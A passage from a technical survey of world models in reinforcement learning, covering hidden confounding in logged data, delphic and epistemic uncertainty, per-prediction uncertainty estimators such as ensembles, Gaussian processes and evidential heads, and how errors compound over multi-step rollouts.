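Confounding can also make a model underrate an action. In *CAR-DESPOT*, Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023) simulate a robot that crosses a small grid to reach a goal. In one cell, next to an electromagnet, the robot's heading is off by 90 degrees 20% of the time, so that a command to go up sends it sideways. The robot cannot sense the error, but its reflexes in that cell depend on it. They choose "up" 85% of the time when the heading is off and 5% of the time when it is correct. Therefore

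p(heading correct | up) = 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.19

The heading was wrong for most of the logged "up" moves, so moving up looks unreliable in the data. Cannizzaro and Kunze estimate that moving up works 19% of the time in the observational data and 72% of the time when a planner chooses it.

A planner that used the observational figure nearly always took a longer route and reached the goal 42 times. One that used the interventional figure took the short route in all 100 runs and reached the goal 53 times. Its average reward was 21.9, compared with 0.7 for the observational planner, but the standard errors were 9.2 and 7.7, so the evidence for a higher reward is weak. When both planners used the true model instead of a learned one, their average rewards were closer, at 15.5 for the interventional planner and 10.8 for the observational one.

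The model was learned from 800,000 samples that included the heading error, so the method assumes that someone with better sensors can measure this hidden factor before the robot works alone. The robot's reflexes could supply some of the same information, since the heading is off 81% of the time when they favour "up". As Cannizzaro and Kunze point out, a policy that uses this clue can beat one that ignores it, just as the intended action helped in FuzzyBear.

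### What the log cannot settle

Each of these corrections needs a record of the bear, the heading error or the agent's own intention. A log of human behaviour may contain none of them. Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that the effects of actions can then be impossible to determine. For example, a demonstrator sees an unrecorded coin toss and picks action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment, the outcome equals the action. In another, the outcome is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, whatever the action. Both environments produce the same logs, because the action and outcome always match. But setting the action to 1 regardless of the coin produces outcome 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second. The theorem concerns the exact distribution of the data, so it holds even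 with infinitely many records and perfect training.

The FuzzyBear log is ambiguous in the same way. There may be two kinds of bear, and the agent chose well. Or there may be only one kind, the agent tossed a coin to decide whether to hug, and any hug gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −0.5 otherwise. Both explanations produce the same log, but the expected reward for hugging every bear is 0.25 under the first and 0.85 under the second.

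Yu also shows that this kind of ignorance can make regret unavoidable. In that example, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5, and an action missing from the log gives 1 in one environment and 0 in another. A learner that sees only the log must choose the untried action with the same probability p in both. Its regret is (1 − p)/2 in one and p/2 in the other, so the worse of the two is at least 0.25. Trying the action once would reveal which environment the learner is in. The proof relies on missing data rather than a hidden cause, but the same argument applies to FuzzyBear. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 0.6 at home and hugging whatever it meets in the forest. If it goes to the forest with probability p, its regret is 0.35p under the two-bear explanation and 0.25(1 − p) under the coin-toss explanation. The worst-case regret is smallest at p ≈ 0.42, where it is about 0.15.

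Another of Yu's results applies to models that predict the future without taking the agent's candidate action as input, as some video-based robot controllers do. Their average prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), cannot fall below the mutual information between action and outcome. If two equally likely actions always lead to different outcomes, the minimum error is one bit. A controller that predicts a future in this way and then infers the matching action can at best reproduce the demonstrator's choices.

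*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) calculates the error from a hidden cause. When an agent sets an action itself, the squared error of the best observational predictor is the unavoidable noise plus the squared difference between the observational and interventional means. In the 90/10 version of FuzzyBear, the predictor's squared error is 0.20 on the logged data and 0.56 + (0.85 − 0.25)² = 0.92 for an agent that hugs every bear.

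They show that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the extra term grows with the square of the hidden factor's strength. They also show that the term can grow, shrink or cancel out as it spreads through connected modules, depending on the connections. In their synthetic test, raising the confounding strength from 0 to 1 increased the observational model's squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The gap narrowed by about half when the observed action became a better indicator of the hidden factor. The exact formulas depend on linearity, and the comparison model was given the causal structure, which a real agent would have to discover.

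Song and Cai also report that their method improved language-model agents on household and customer-service tasks. Those gains are weaker evidence about confounding, because on one of the benchmarks, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% without changing the causal structure.

### Delphic uncertainty

If several explanations fit the log, an agent can at least measure how much they differ. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*. They assume that each episode has a hidden context z, such as a patient's medical history, which the logged decision-maker knew but the learner doesn't. A compatible world is a complete account of how the data arose that exactly reproduces the distribution of logged trajectories. It specifies the possible contexts and their probabilities, the starting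 states, the transitions, the rewards and the behaviour policy. Both explanations of the FuzzyBear log are compatible worlds.

Let Q be the predicted return of an action under the policy being evaluated, w a compatible world and θ the parameters of a model fitted within that world. Applying the law of total variance twice gives

Var(Q) = E_w E_θ[ Var(Q | θ, w) ] + E_w[ Var_θ( E[Q | θ, w] ) ] + Var_w( E_θ E[Q | θ, w] )

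From left to right, the terms are the aleatoric, epistemic and delphic uncertainty. The epistemic term vanishes with unlimited data, and the aleatoric term also vanishes in a deterministic environment. The delphic term can remain in both cases.

Take hugging every bear, with unlimited data and equal weight on the two worlds.

- Aleatoric part: the variance is 0.5625 in the two-bear world and 0.2025 in the coin-toss world, and the average is 0.3825.
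- Epistemic part: 0.
- Delphic part: the means are 0.25 and 0.85, and the variance between them is 0.09.

The delphic standard deviation is 0.3. An ensemble trained in the usual way would show almost no uncertainty about the model, because all its members would predict 0.85.

### Estimating it

Nobody can list every compatible world, so Pace and colleagues train a small number. Each is a neural network with three parts. An encoder takes a logged trajectory and outputs a distribution over z, a policy network predicts the logged action from the state and z, and a value network predicts the return from the state, action and z. Despite the name, these worlds do not predict next states. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises distributions over z that are far from the prior, an assumed starting distribution.

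The method makes the worlds differ by varying the dimension of z from 1 to 16 and the prior variance from 0.01 to 1. Each world estimates the return of the new policy by reweighting its predictions with π(a | s) / π_b(a | s, z), the new policy's action probability divided by the old policy's. The variance of these estimates across worlds is the delphic uncertainty. Within each world, disagreement among five copies trained on resampled data gives the epistemic uncertainty, and the spread that each copy predicts gives the aleatoric uncertainty. The method subtracts a multiple of the delphic uncertainty from the learning target so that the policy avoids actions whose value depends on the choice of world.

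The researchers first tested the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment. In the simulation, 20% of patients are diabetic, and this information is available to the doctor but not to the learner. The log contains 10,000 steps, with a random treatment 10% of the time. The researchers measured the strength of confounding by Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden context changes the probability of an action. (In the 90/10 FuzzyBear log, Γ is 9.) Γ was 100 in the original sepsis data, and they varied it between 1 and 100.

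With ten worlds, the three estimates behaved as intended. More data reduced the epistemic estimate most, noisier rewards raised the aleatoric estimate most, and stronger confounding raised the delphic estimate most. More data did not reduce the delphic estimate, which was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment in the simulation whose effect depends on diabetes. The penalised policy earned higher returns than three standard methods, and its advantage was larger under stronger confounding.

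The second test used 15 worlds and records of more than 33,000 stays in a Swiss intensive care unit. The task was to decide when to give fluids and vasopressors. The researchers hid up to 14 recorded variables from the learner, then used those variables to estimate each policy's performance on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the delphic method with imitation of the doctors and with Conservative Q-Learning, which learns from fixed data and keeps its value estimates low for rarely seen actions. The delphic method adds its own penalty to Conservative Q-Learning.

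| Hidden from the learner | Γ | Imitation | Conservative Q-Learning | Delphic penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Nothing | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The 95% intervals extend 0.5 to 1.7 points either way, so the penalty helped when confounding was strong and made no clear difference when it was weak or absent. Six clinicians who compared treatments without knowing their source also preferred the delphic policy to imitation under strong confounding, but they preferred imitation when they could see more of the patient's background. The scores are estimated from records, not measured by treating patients. Doctors also act on things that no record contains, and neither the learner nor the evaluation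 could account for those.

The main weakness is the choice of worlds. In FuzzyBear, the log fixes the value of hugging only for the half of visits on which the agent hugged. On the rest, the reward for a hug could have been anything from −0.5 to 1. The value of hugging every bear can therefore be anywhere between 0.175 and 0.925 in compatible worlds, and there is no basis in the data for weighting one world more than another. A trained network can also fit this log well while ignoring z, as in the coin-toss explanation. If all 15 networks did that, their estimates would all be 0.85 and the measured delphic uncertainty would be close to zero, so a low figure is not evidence that confounding is absent. Pace and colleagues chose the number of worlds by checking that the estimate had levelled off compared with 20 worlds, but the same explanations may be missing from all 20 networks if their designs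 are similar. Pace and colleagues leave open how best to choose the worlds.

Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, takes an expert's upper limit on Γ and computes the range of values consistent with it. That range covers every explanation within the limit, but it is often too wide to guide decisions, and someone has to justify the limit.

### When there is no confounding

Confounding requires a factor that influenced the action, affects the outcome and is missing from the model's inputs. For example, if the agent hugged more on sunny days but the weather had no effect on the bears, leaving out the weather would not bias the model.

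Confounding is absent when the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, or when the actions were random, like the pushes in Zhong et al. Yu formalizes this with three conditions under which observational and interventional predictions agree. First, the recorded outcome must be the one the action would have produced if it had been set deliberately. Second, among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action must be unrelated to the outcome each action would have produced. Third, every action in question must have had some chance of occurring.

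Randomisation guarantees this for the next action, but hidden factors that persist can still cause errors over several steps. Suppose half the blocks are heavy. A hard push moves every light block and half of the heavy ones to a far mark, and a gentle push moves half of the light blocks and none of the heavy ones. If the first push is hard or gentle at random, 75% of the blocks at the far mark are light. If the first push is always gentle, all the blocks there are light. A model trained on the random pushes that receives only the block's position will therefore be wrong about the second push when the first is always gentle, even though every action in its data was random. A model that also receives the first push predicts the second one's effect correctly.

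A model can therefore use history in place of a hidden factor if the history contains enough information about it. In *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) treat unseen masses and friction as factors that affect both the present state and the next one, and train a network to estimate them from observations. They prove that a model can recover the effect of moving or removing an object if this estimate converges to the true factor. For the blocks, one gentle push that sends a block to the far mark is enough to show that it is light. In FuzzyBear, each visit brings a new bear, so no amount of history shows which one comes next.

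## Estimating uncertainty for a single prediction

Even when no hidden cause distorts the log, a model is unreliable for state-action pairs with few similar transitions in the log. An uncertainty estimator takes a state and an action and returns a score that should be high for such pairs, so an agent can check a prediction before acting on it. The common estimators measure different things, and some return a low score for an action that nobody has tried.

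### Sharpness, agreement and support

Suppose a robot has pushed blocks gently in the middle of a table, hard in the middle, and gently near the edge, 100 times each. Gentle pushes move a block 2 cm and hard ones 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The robot has never pushed a block hard near the edge, which would knock it onto the floor. The log contains both this state and this action, but never together.

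A model that adds an effect of position to an effect of force predicts 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 cm for the missing combination, with the usual standard deviation of 0.5 cm. This prediction is sharp, and predictions from models fitted to other logs of the same size would differ by only about 0.5 × √(3/100) ≈ 0.09 cm. But the prediction has no support, because the log contains no such push.

A prediction can also be wide even when it has plenty of support and the models agree. This happens, for example, after 10,000 repetitions of a push that scatters the block.

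*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case from a simulated control task in which an ordinary world model's prediction was as sharp for a scene and an action that had never occurred together as for a pair in its data.

### Predicted variance and entropy

The cheapest score is the spread of the model's own prediction. The network receives the state and action and returns a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Training minimises the Gaussian loss, here for a whole state vector instead of one coordinate:

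½ [ (s′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s′ − μ) + log det Σ ]

The uncertainty score is the predicted variance or the entropy. For a model that assigns probabilities p_i to a list of possible next states, the entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one state has probability 1.

Near the table's edge, this score is an extrapolation, like the prediction. The spread can also come from noise or ignorance. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) advises researchers to separate the two in models that generate many possible futures. It also warns that diverse samples are useful only if they cover the feasible outcomes and preserve their relative risks.

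### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

An ensemble often has five to ten networks, which start training from different random weights. Each may also train on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the log. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes each member's variance as representing noise and the combined prediction as a mixture of the members' Gaussians.

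The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement by the average squared distance of the M members' predictions from their mean μ̄:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ μ_m(s, a) − μ̄(s, a) ‖²

Another score is the largest distance between any two members' mean predictions, max ‖ μ_i − μ_j ‖. Some methods use the largest variance that any member predicts, or the total variance, which combines noise and disagreement. These scores can rank the same pushes differently. Pushes A and B from the earlier example have equal total variance, but the five models' means ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 cm for A and from 0.8 to 1.2 cm for B, so the largest distance is 0.2 cm for A and 0.4 cm for B.

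| Score | Push A | Push B |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared disagreement | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Total variance | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Other scores, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare whole distributions. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the divergence is (μ_1 − μ_2)² / 2σ². A difference of 0.1 cm between the means gives 0.125 when σ is 0.2 cm and 50 when σ is 0.01 cm, so a small error in a predicted variance can dominate the score.

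### Why members differ away from the data, and why they may not

Fitting straight lines shows why disagreement can grow with distance from the data. If N logged pushes have forces x_i with mean x̄, and the noise has variance σ², then the fitted line's height at force x has variance

σ² [ 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)² ]

With 100 pushes whose forces have a standard deviation of 1, lines fitted to different samples differ by about 0.1σ at the average force and by about σ ten units away, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The lines all pass near the data, but small differences in slope move them further apart with distance. Neural networks are more flexible than lines, and away from the data their outputs also depend on the random starting weights.

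But every member of that ensemble is a straight line. If a hard push tips the block over, none of the lines predicts it, and their disagreement reflects only uncertainty about the slope. Neural networks with the same architecture and training data can also share an assumption, as the models of the table's edge did.

A second cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal features. The risk is greater if ensemble members share part of their network. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) attaches five prediction heads to one recurrent network. This takes less compute than training five full networks, but if the shared part discards the difference between the middle and the edge of the table, none of the heads can recover it.

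### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that specifies how similar the outcomes of two inputs should be. Its uncertainty about the outcome at a new input x is

k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where K contains the kernel values between logged inputs, k those between x and each logged input, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the reduction due to similar pushes in the log.

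The kernel determines which logged data support a prediction. Suppose the position kernel assigns zero similarity between the edge and the middle, and the force kernel assigns zero similarity between gentle and hard pushes. Multiplying the kernels makes a hard push near the edge unlike anything in the log, so the uncertainty for that push stays at its starting value. Adding them gives the additive model again, and the uncertainty is close to zero.

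The main practical limit is the time needed to invert the matrix, which grows with the cube of the number of logged pushes, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that ensembles rarely match the uncertainty coverage of Gaussian processes, though it illustrates the comparison on a small one-dimensional problem. It also tests deep kernel learning, which applies a Gaussian process to features from a neural network. An approximate version trained more than 15 times faster than the exact one, but relying on learned features makes feature collapse possible again.

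### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, runs the same state and action through the network several times, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty score. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation* uses ten passes.

The method needs only one trained network, but its score depends heavily on p. For an output that is a weighted sum of units h_i with weights w_i, the variance is

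p / (1 − p) × Σ (w_i h_i)²

This formula does not include the amount of data. If the weights have converged, adding a million more pushes to the training data does not change the score, even though the model's real uncertainty has fallen.

### Distance from the training features

A feature-distance estimator ignores the prediction and asks how far an input is from the training data. If f is the network's feature vector for the input, and m and C are the mean and covariance of the training features, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of

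(f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m)

Other versions use the distance to the k-th nearest training example. Random network distillation trains one network to match the output of a fixed random network on the training data, then uses the error between them on a new input as the uncertainty score.

Many such scores take only the state as input. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) points out that they were mostly designed for static inputs, not for futures that depend on actions. A state-only score would rate every push near the table's edge as equally familiar. Including the action can fix this. If we code the two positions as 0 and 1, and the two forces likewise, the missing combination has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.83, compared with 1.41 for each combination in the log. But distance does not measure whether the model is wrong. Changing the table's colour may put an image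 far from the data without affecting how the block moves.

### How well the scores track errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared ensemble uncertainty scores under a change of policy. They trained ensembles on logs from two simulated locomotion tasks and tested them on logs from other policies. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any safeguard, chose the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their states and actions in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the model's squared error.

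| Score | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of total variance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

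The simple scores did well, but the two that rely on the exact shape of the predicted distributions did badly. On HalfCheetah, every useful score got worse once policies had exploited the model, which is when an agent most needs a reliable score.

The scores also tracked error better than they tracked support, meaning how close an input is to the logged data. The best score separated the largest tenth of errors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90, and the tenth of inputs farthest from the logged data with an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Lu and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because a policy can then use accurate predictions that lie far from the logged data.

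Because these simulators are deterministic, any variance a network predicts reflects its own errors. This may explain why the largest predicted variance worked so well as an uncertainty score. On a task such as pushing, that score would also rise for actions whose outcomes are noisy but well understood.

Later comparisons have not shown any one method to be clearly best. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* found no appreciable gain from using more than ten ensemble members, whereas Lu and colleagues found that the best number varied with the task, the data and the score. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) tested seven estimators based on output probabilities, dropout and a three-member ensemble. On a dataset of first-person video, all seven had rank correlations of roughly 0.26 to 0.30, and they nearly always led to the same decision about whether to act or defer. But the models tested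 were classifiers, so the result may not carry over to models that predict the effects of actions.

### Evidential heads

An evidential head is an output layer that predicts its own epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of one distribution over outcomes, it returns a distribution over possible distributions. For a numerical outcome it returns four numbers, γ, ν, α and β. The predicted mean is γ, and the epistemic variance is

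β / ((α − 1) ν)

Different parameter values can give exactly the same prediction. With α = 3, the pairs ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 9, β = 1.8 both predict the same outcome distribution, with a total variance of 1, but the epistemic part is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. A loss that depends only on the predicted distribution is equal for both pairs, so minimizing it doesn't determine how much of the variance is epistemic.

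Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proved this ambiguity for both numerical outcomes and classes in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They also retrained an ordinary classifier on 100 fresh datasets to measure how much its predictions varied. The evidential heads' uncertainty estimates differed substantially from that variation, with or without the usual regulariser.

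### The Lucid World Model

Wen and colleagues build an evidential head into the world model itself. Their Lucid World Model works with latent states made of categorical variables. In DreamerV3, a widely used world model, there are 32 such variables with 32 classes each. For each variable, the transition network takes the latent state and action and outputs a number ℓ_i per class. A standard model turns these numbers into probabilities and mixes in a fixed 1% of the uniform distribution. The Lucid World Model reads them as amounts of evidence:

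e_i = log(1 + exp(ℓ_i)), S = Σ e_i

u = W / (W + S)

p_i = (1 − u) · e_i / S + u / K

Here K is the number of classes, W is a constant, usually 2, and u is the doubt, which cannot fall below 0.01. Wen and colleagues give an example with three classes and evidence of 6, 2 and 0. The total evidence is 8, so the doubt is 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.2, and the predicted probabilities are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. With no evidence, the doubt is 1 and the prediction is uniform. By the same formula, a standard model's fixed 1% is equivalent to assuming 198 units of evidence for every transition.

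Predictive accuracy alone does not determine S, for the reason that Jürgens and colleagues give. Training therefore adds a regulariser for each variable:

β_u · KL( Dirichlet(e + W/K) ‖ Dirichlet(W/K) )

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors, and the one on the right represents no evidence. The regulariser pushes evidence towards zero, while the prediction loss keeps it high where fitting the data requires a sharp prediction. A new observation adds its evidence to the predicted evidence, so it can only lower the doubt.

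The trust in one imagined step is τ = (1 − u) / 0.99, with u averaged over the latent variables. Trust multiplies along a trajectory:

C_n = τ_1 × τ_2 × … × τ_n

Suppose the doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 elsewhere. Trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, and then stays at 0.37, because every later state depends on the two doubtful ones. In training, the agent uses

R_t = r_t + γ [ (1 − λτ_{t+1}) v(s_{t+1}) + λτ_{t+1} R_{t+1} ]

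where v is a learned estimate of a state's value and λ is a constant. Low trust shifts weight from the imagined future to v.

To choose between plans, the agent multiplies each imagined reward and the final value estimate by the trust accumulated so far. This favours caution only when rewards are positive. If the reward were minus the distance to a target, shrinking it towards zero would make a low-trust plan look better.

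### Seventeen readouts on four world models

Wen and colleagues compared the doubt with seventeen other readouts, eleven in each of two tests. The readouts included entropy, reconstruction error, dropout, feature distances, ensembles and an evidential head fitted to an existing model's features. The tests used the world models DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, EMERALD and OC-STORM.

In one test, a door in the maze opened onto a room that had been sealed during training. The readouts had to distinguish frames of this new room from familiar frames.

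| World model | Doubt (AUROC) | Best other readout (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48, separate evidential head |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66, random network distillation |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85, separate evidential head |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75, entropy |

On DreamerV3, an ensemble of three separately trained models scored 0.21, so it rated the new room as more familiar than the old maze. The new room had the same wall textures, and the models made similar, sharp predictions for it. Reversing the score would give 0.79, slightly better than the doubt, but an engineer could not know in advance to reverse it.

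The other test is closer to a policy shift. Starting from real states, the researchers replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and divided each readout's value under the random actions by its value under the original ones. The doubt had the highest ratio in all 16 combinations of model and task. Its lead ranged from large (2.33 against 1.14 for DreamerV3 on a running task) to negligible (1.15 against 1.14 for R2-Dreamer in the game Crafter). Dropout was erratic across models; on the same walking task, its score rose more than fourfold with OC-STORM and fell by 95% with EMERALD. The separate evidential head's score barely changed, with ratios from 0.99 to 1.03. Applying the doubt formula to the unmodified models did little better, so the gain depended on the new training.

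A ratio is an imperfect way to compare readouts, because a score that always rises from 10.0 to 10.5 separates the two cases perfectly but has a ratio of only 1.05. The usual standard, an ensemble of separately trained models, is included only in the maze test and only for DreamerV3.

### Falls, a dead end and a survival game

In the running task, the doubt crossed its alarm threshold before each of twenty consecutive falls, by a median of four steps. The entropy of the same predictions provided no advance warning of any of them. Detecting all twenty falls is a strong result, but it does not measure how often the alarm goes off without a fall following.

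The navigation result comes from a maze with a dead end whose walls the researchers repainted after training. They ran the same agent twice with the same random seed. In one run, the agent turned around whenever its estimated uncertainty stayed above the threshold for three frames. It turned at step 24 and reached the goal at step 190. In the other run, which did not use the uncertainty estimate, the agent circled in the dead end until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362. This is a single pair of runs, and turning around is useful in any dead end, so a comparison with an agent that turns at random times would help show what the uncertainty estimate contributed. On the two altered maps, 143 of the 145 turns triggered by uncertainty took place inside a changed room, so their timing was far from random.

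The test in Crafter, a survival game, used more runs but showed a smaller effect. Over 50 seeds, choosing between imagined futures by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps (p = 0.041).

### Does the new training rule answer the criticism?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that none of the usual losses trains a network to report its epistemic uncertainty accurately. Their main example is a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads. The learner reports a distribution Q over θ, and its loss is the average prediction loss when θ is drawn from Q. For the usual convex losses, moving all of Q's probability to its mean never increases this average. The loss is therefore minimised by a Q concentrated on a single point, so the learner reports complete certainty about θ whether it has seen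 ten tosses or a million.

A regulariser with weight λ can keep Q spread out, but then λ determines the uncertainty. If training applies the regulariser at every toss, the best Q under the logarithmic loss is

Beta( 1 + h/λ, 1 + (1 − h)/λ )

where h is the observed share of heads. The number of tosses has dropped out. With λ = 0.01, the learner reports the uncertainty appropriate to 100 tosses, however many it has seen. Bengs and colleagues trace this to having one prior per training example, where ordinary Bayesian learning has one for the whole dataset.

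The Lucid World Model avoids the collapse to complete certainty because its prediction loss depends on the mean prediction rather than an average over Q. This loss does not determine the total evidence, so the regulariser selects the smallest total compatible with the prediction. In the example with evidence of 6, 2 and 0, totals of 8, 18 and 198 can all produce the same prediction, and the regulariser selects 8.

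It is less clear whether that total reflects experience. Wen and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each state-action pair has its own evidence. A pair with N visits incurs the prediction loss N times and the regulariser once, so the influence of β_u shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and a pair with no visits has a doubt of 1. This would answer the objection, but they write the actual training loss with a regulariser term for each transition, so a pair with N visits incurs both terms N times and N cancels, as it does for the coin. A pair with no visits contributes nothing to that loss, so its doubt depends on how the network generalises from other pairs. For that step, they rely on their experiments.

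Noise can also raise the doubt. For predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the smallest possible total gives a doubt of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, even after 1,000 visits. A simple count would give 0.002. This effect matters less with 32 classes, since it requires every class to be fairly likely.

The training rule therefore addresses the objection about false certainty but not the one about scale. In one training run of the Lucid World Model, the one-step error fell about 25-fold while the doubt only halved, from 0.194 to 0.093. The experiments do support using the doubt as a relative signal, since it was higher for unfamiliar transitions than for familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues note that a relative signal is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, and *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen and Wornell, 2024) also concludes that evidential methods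 are better understood as detectors of this kind.

However, multiplying trust along a trajectory requires doubt to have a meaningful scale. A constant doubt of 0.093 leaves a trust of 0.27 after 15 steps, while half that doubt would leave 0.57. In practice, the agent may tolerate some error in the scale. On a walking task, its return stayed between 924 and 949 as β_u varied from 0.0003 to 0.01.

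## How error and uncertainty build up over several predicted steps

An uncertainty score applies to a single prediction, but planners and policies usually work with whole rollouts. From the second step on, the model's input is its own previous prediction, which contains an error. Whether that error grows or shrinks depends partly on the environment.

### A small error in a linear system

Let x be the block's distance from the middle of the table, in centimetres. At every step the real environment multiplies this distance by a number a:

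x_{t+1} = a · x_t

A learned model has the right multiplier but adds a constant error δ to each prediction. If the model and the real block start from the same place, the gap between them after H steps is

e_H = δ · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1))

The table shows this gap, in centimetres, for δ = 0.1.

| Shape of the table | a | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dished, so the block slides back to the middle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
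| Flat | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Domed, so the block slides outwards | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 18.7 |

The one-step error is the same in every row, so a test on single transitions would not tell the three cases apart.

The gap also depends on whether the errors point the same way. If the flat-table model made an independent random error at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, the errors would partly cancel. After 20 steps the gap would have a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 cm, compared with 2 cm for the constant error.

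For any deterministic environment f and model f̂, the gap after the next step has two parts:

f̂(x̂_t) − f(x_t) = [ f̂(x̂_t) − f(x̂_t) ] + [ f(x̂_t) − f(x_t) ]

The first bracket is the model's one-step error at the state the rollout has reached. The second is the existing gap between the predicted and true states after the real environment's dynamics have increased or reduced it. Ensemble disagreement and similar scores estimate only the first.

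### Redrawing the ensemble member or keeping it

PETS, a planner built by Chua and colleagues, represents uncertainty about the future with 20 "particles", which all start as copies of the current state. For each candidate action sequence, the planner moves every particle forward by sampling from the model's predictions, then scores the sequence by the average reward over the particles. The model is an ensemble of five networks, so the planner needs a rule for choosing which one moves each particle. Chua and colleagues tested TS1, which randomly picks a network for each particle at every step, and TS∞, which keeps each particle on one network for the whole rollout.

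TS∞ assumes that the environment follows one fixed but unknown rule. If a network overestimates how far a push moves the block, it does so on every push, and its errors add up. TS1 in effect treats uncertainty about the rule as fresh noise at each step, so one network's overestimates partly cancel another's underestimates.

Take push B from the earlier example, for which the five networks predict between 0.8 and 1.2 cm. The variance between their means is 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.024. If the robot repeats this push ten times on a flat table, the variance of the predicted total distance is

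TS∞: 10² × 0.02 + 10 × 0.024 = 2.24

TS1: 10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.024 = 0.44

Both rules predict a mean of 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm for TS∞ and 0.66 cm for TS1. If the network with the highest mean is right, the block travels about 12 cm, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the TS∞ mean but 3.0 above the TS1 mean. TS1 therefore assigns very little probability to an outcome that one of its five networks predicts.

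Real errors are often less consistent than this. A network may overestimate pushes near the table's edge and underestimate them in the middle, so some errors cancel even under TS∞. Another advantage of TS∞ is that it keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate over the whole rollout. The variance between the five groups' averages is epistemic (2.0 in the example), and the average variance within a group is aleatoric (0.24). Under TS1, each particle has usually passed through several networks, so there are no such groups to compare.

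In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the choice of model affected performance more than the way the planner propagated uncertainty. They also tried moment matching, which replaces the particles with a single Gaussian at every step, and found it competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on a simulated running task. Following only the mean prediction takes the least computation, but it lets small biases compound and doesn't indicate how accurate the predicted state is. PETS replans after every real step, which probably limits the damage from a poor long-range prediction, but a policy trained on thousands of imagined steps lacks this protection.

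### Short branches from real states

The simplest protection is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which picks a random state from the real data, runs the current policy inside the model for k steps and stores the result as training data. The starting states come from all along the real trajectories, so the policy can train on late stages of a task without long rollouts.

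Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far the return from such branches can exceed the real return. Combining two of its terms gives

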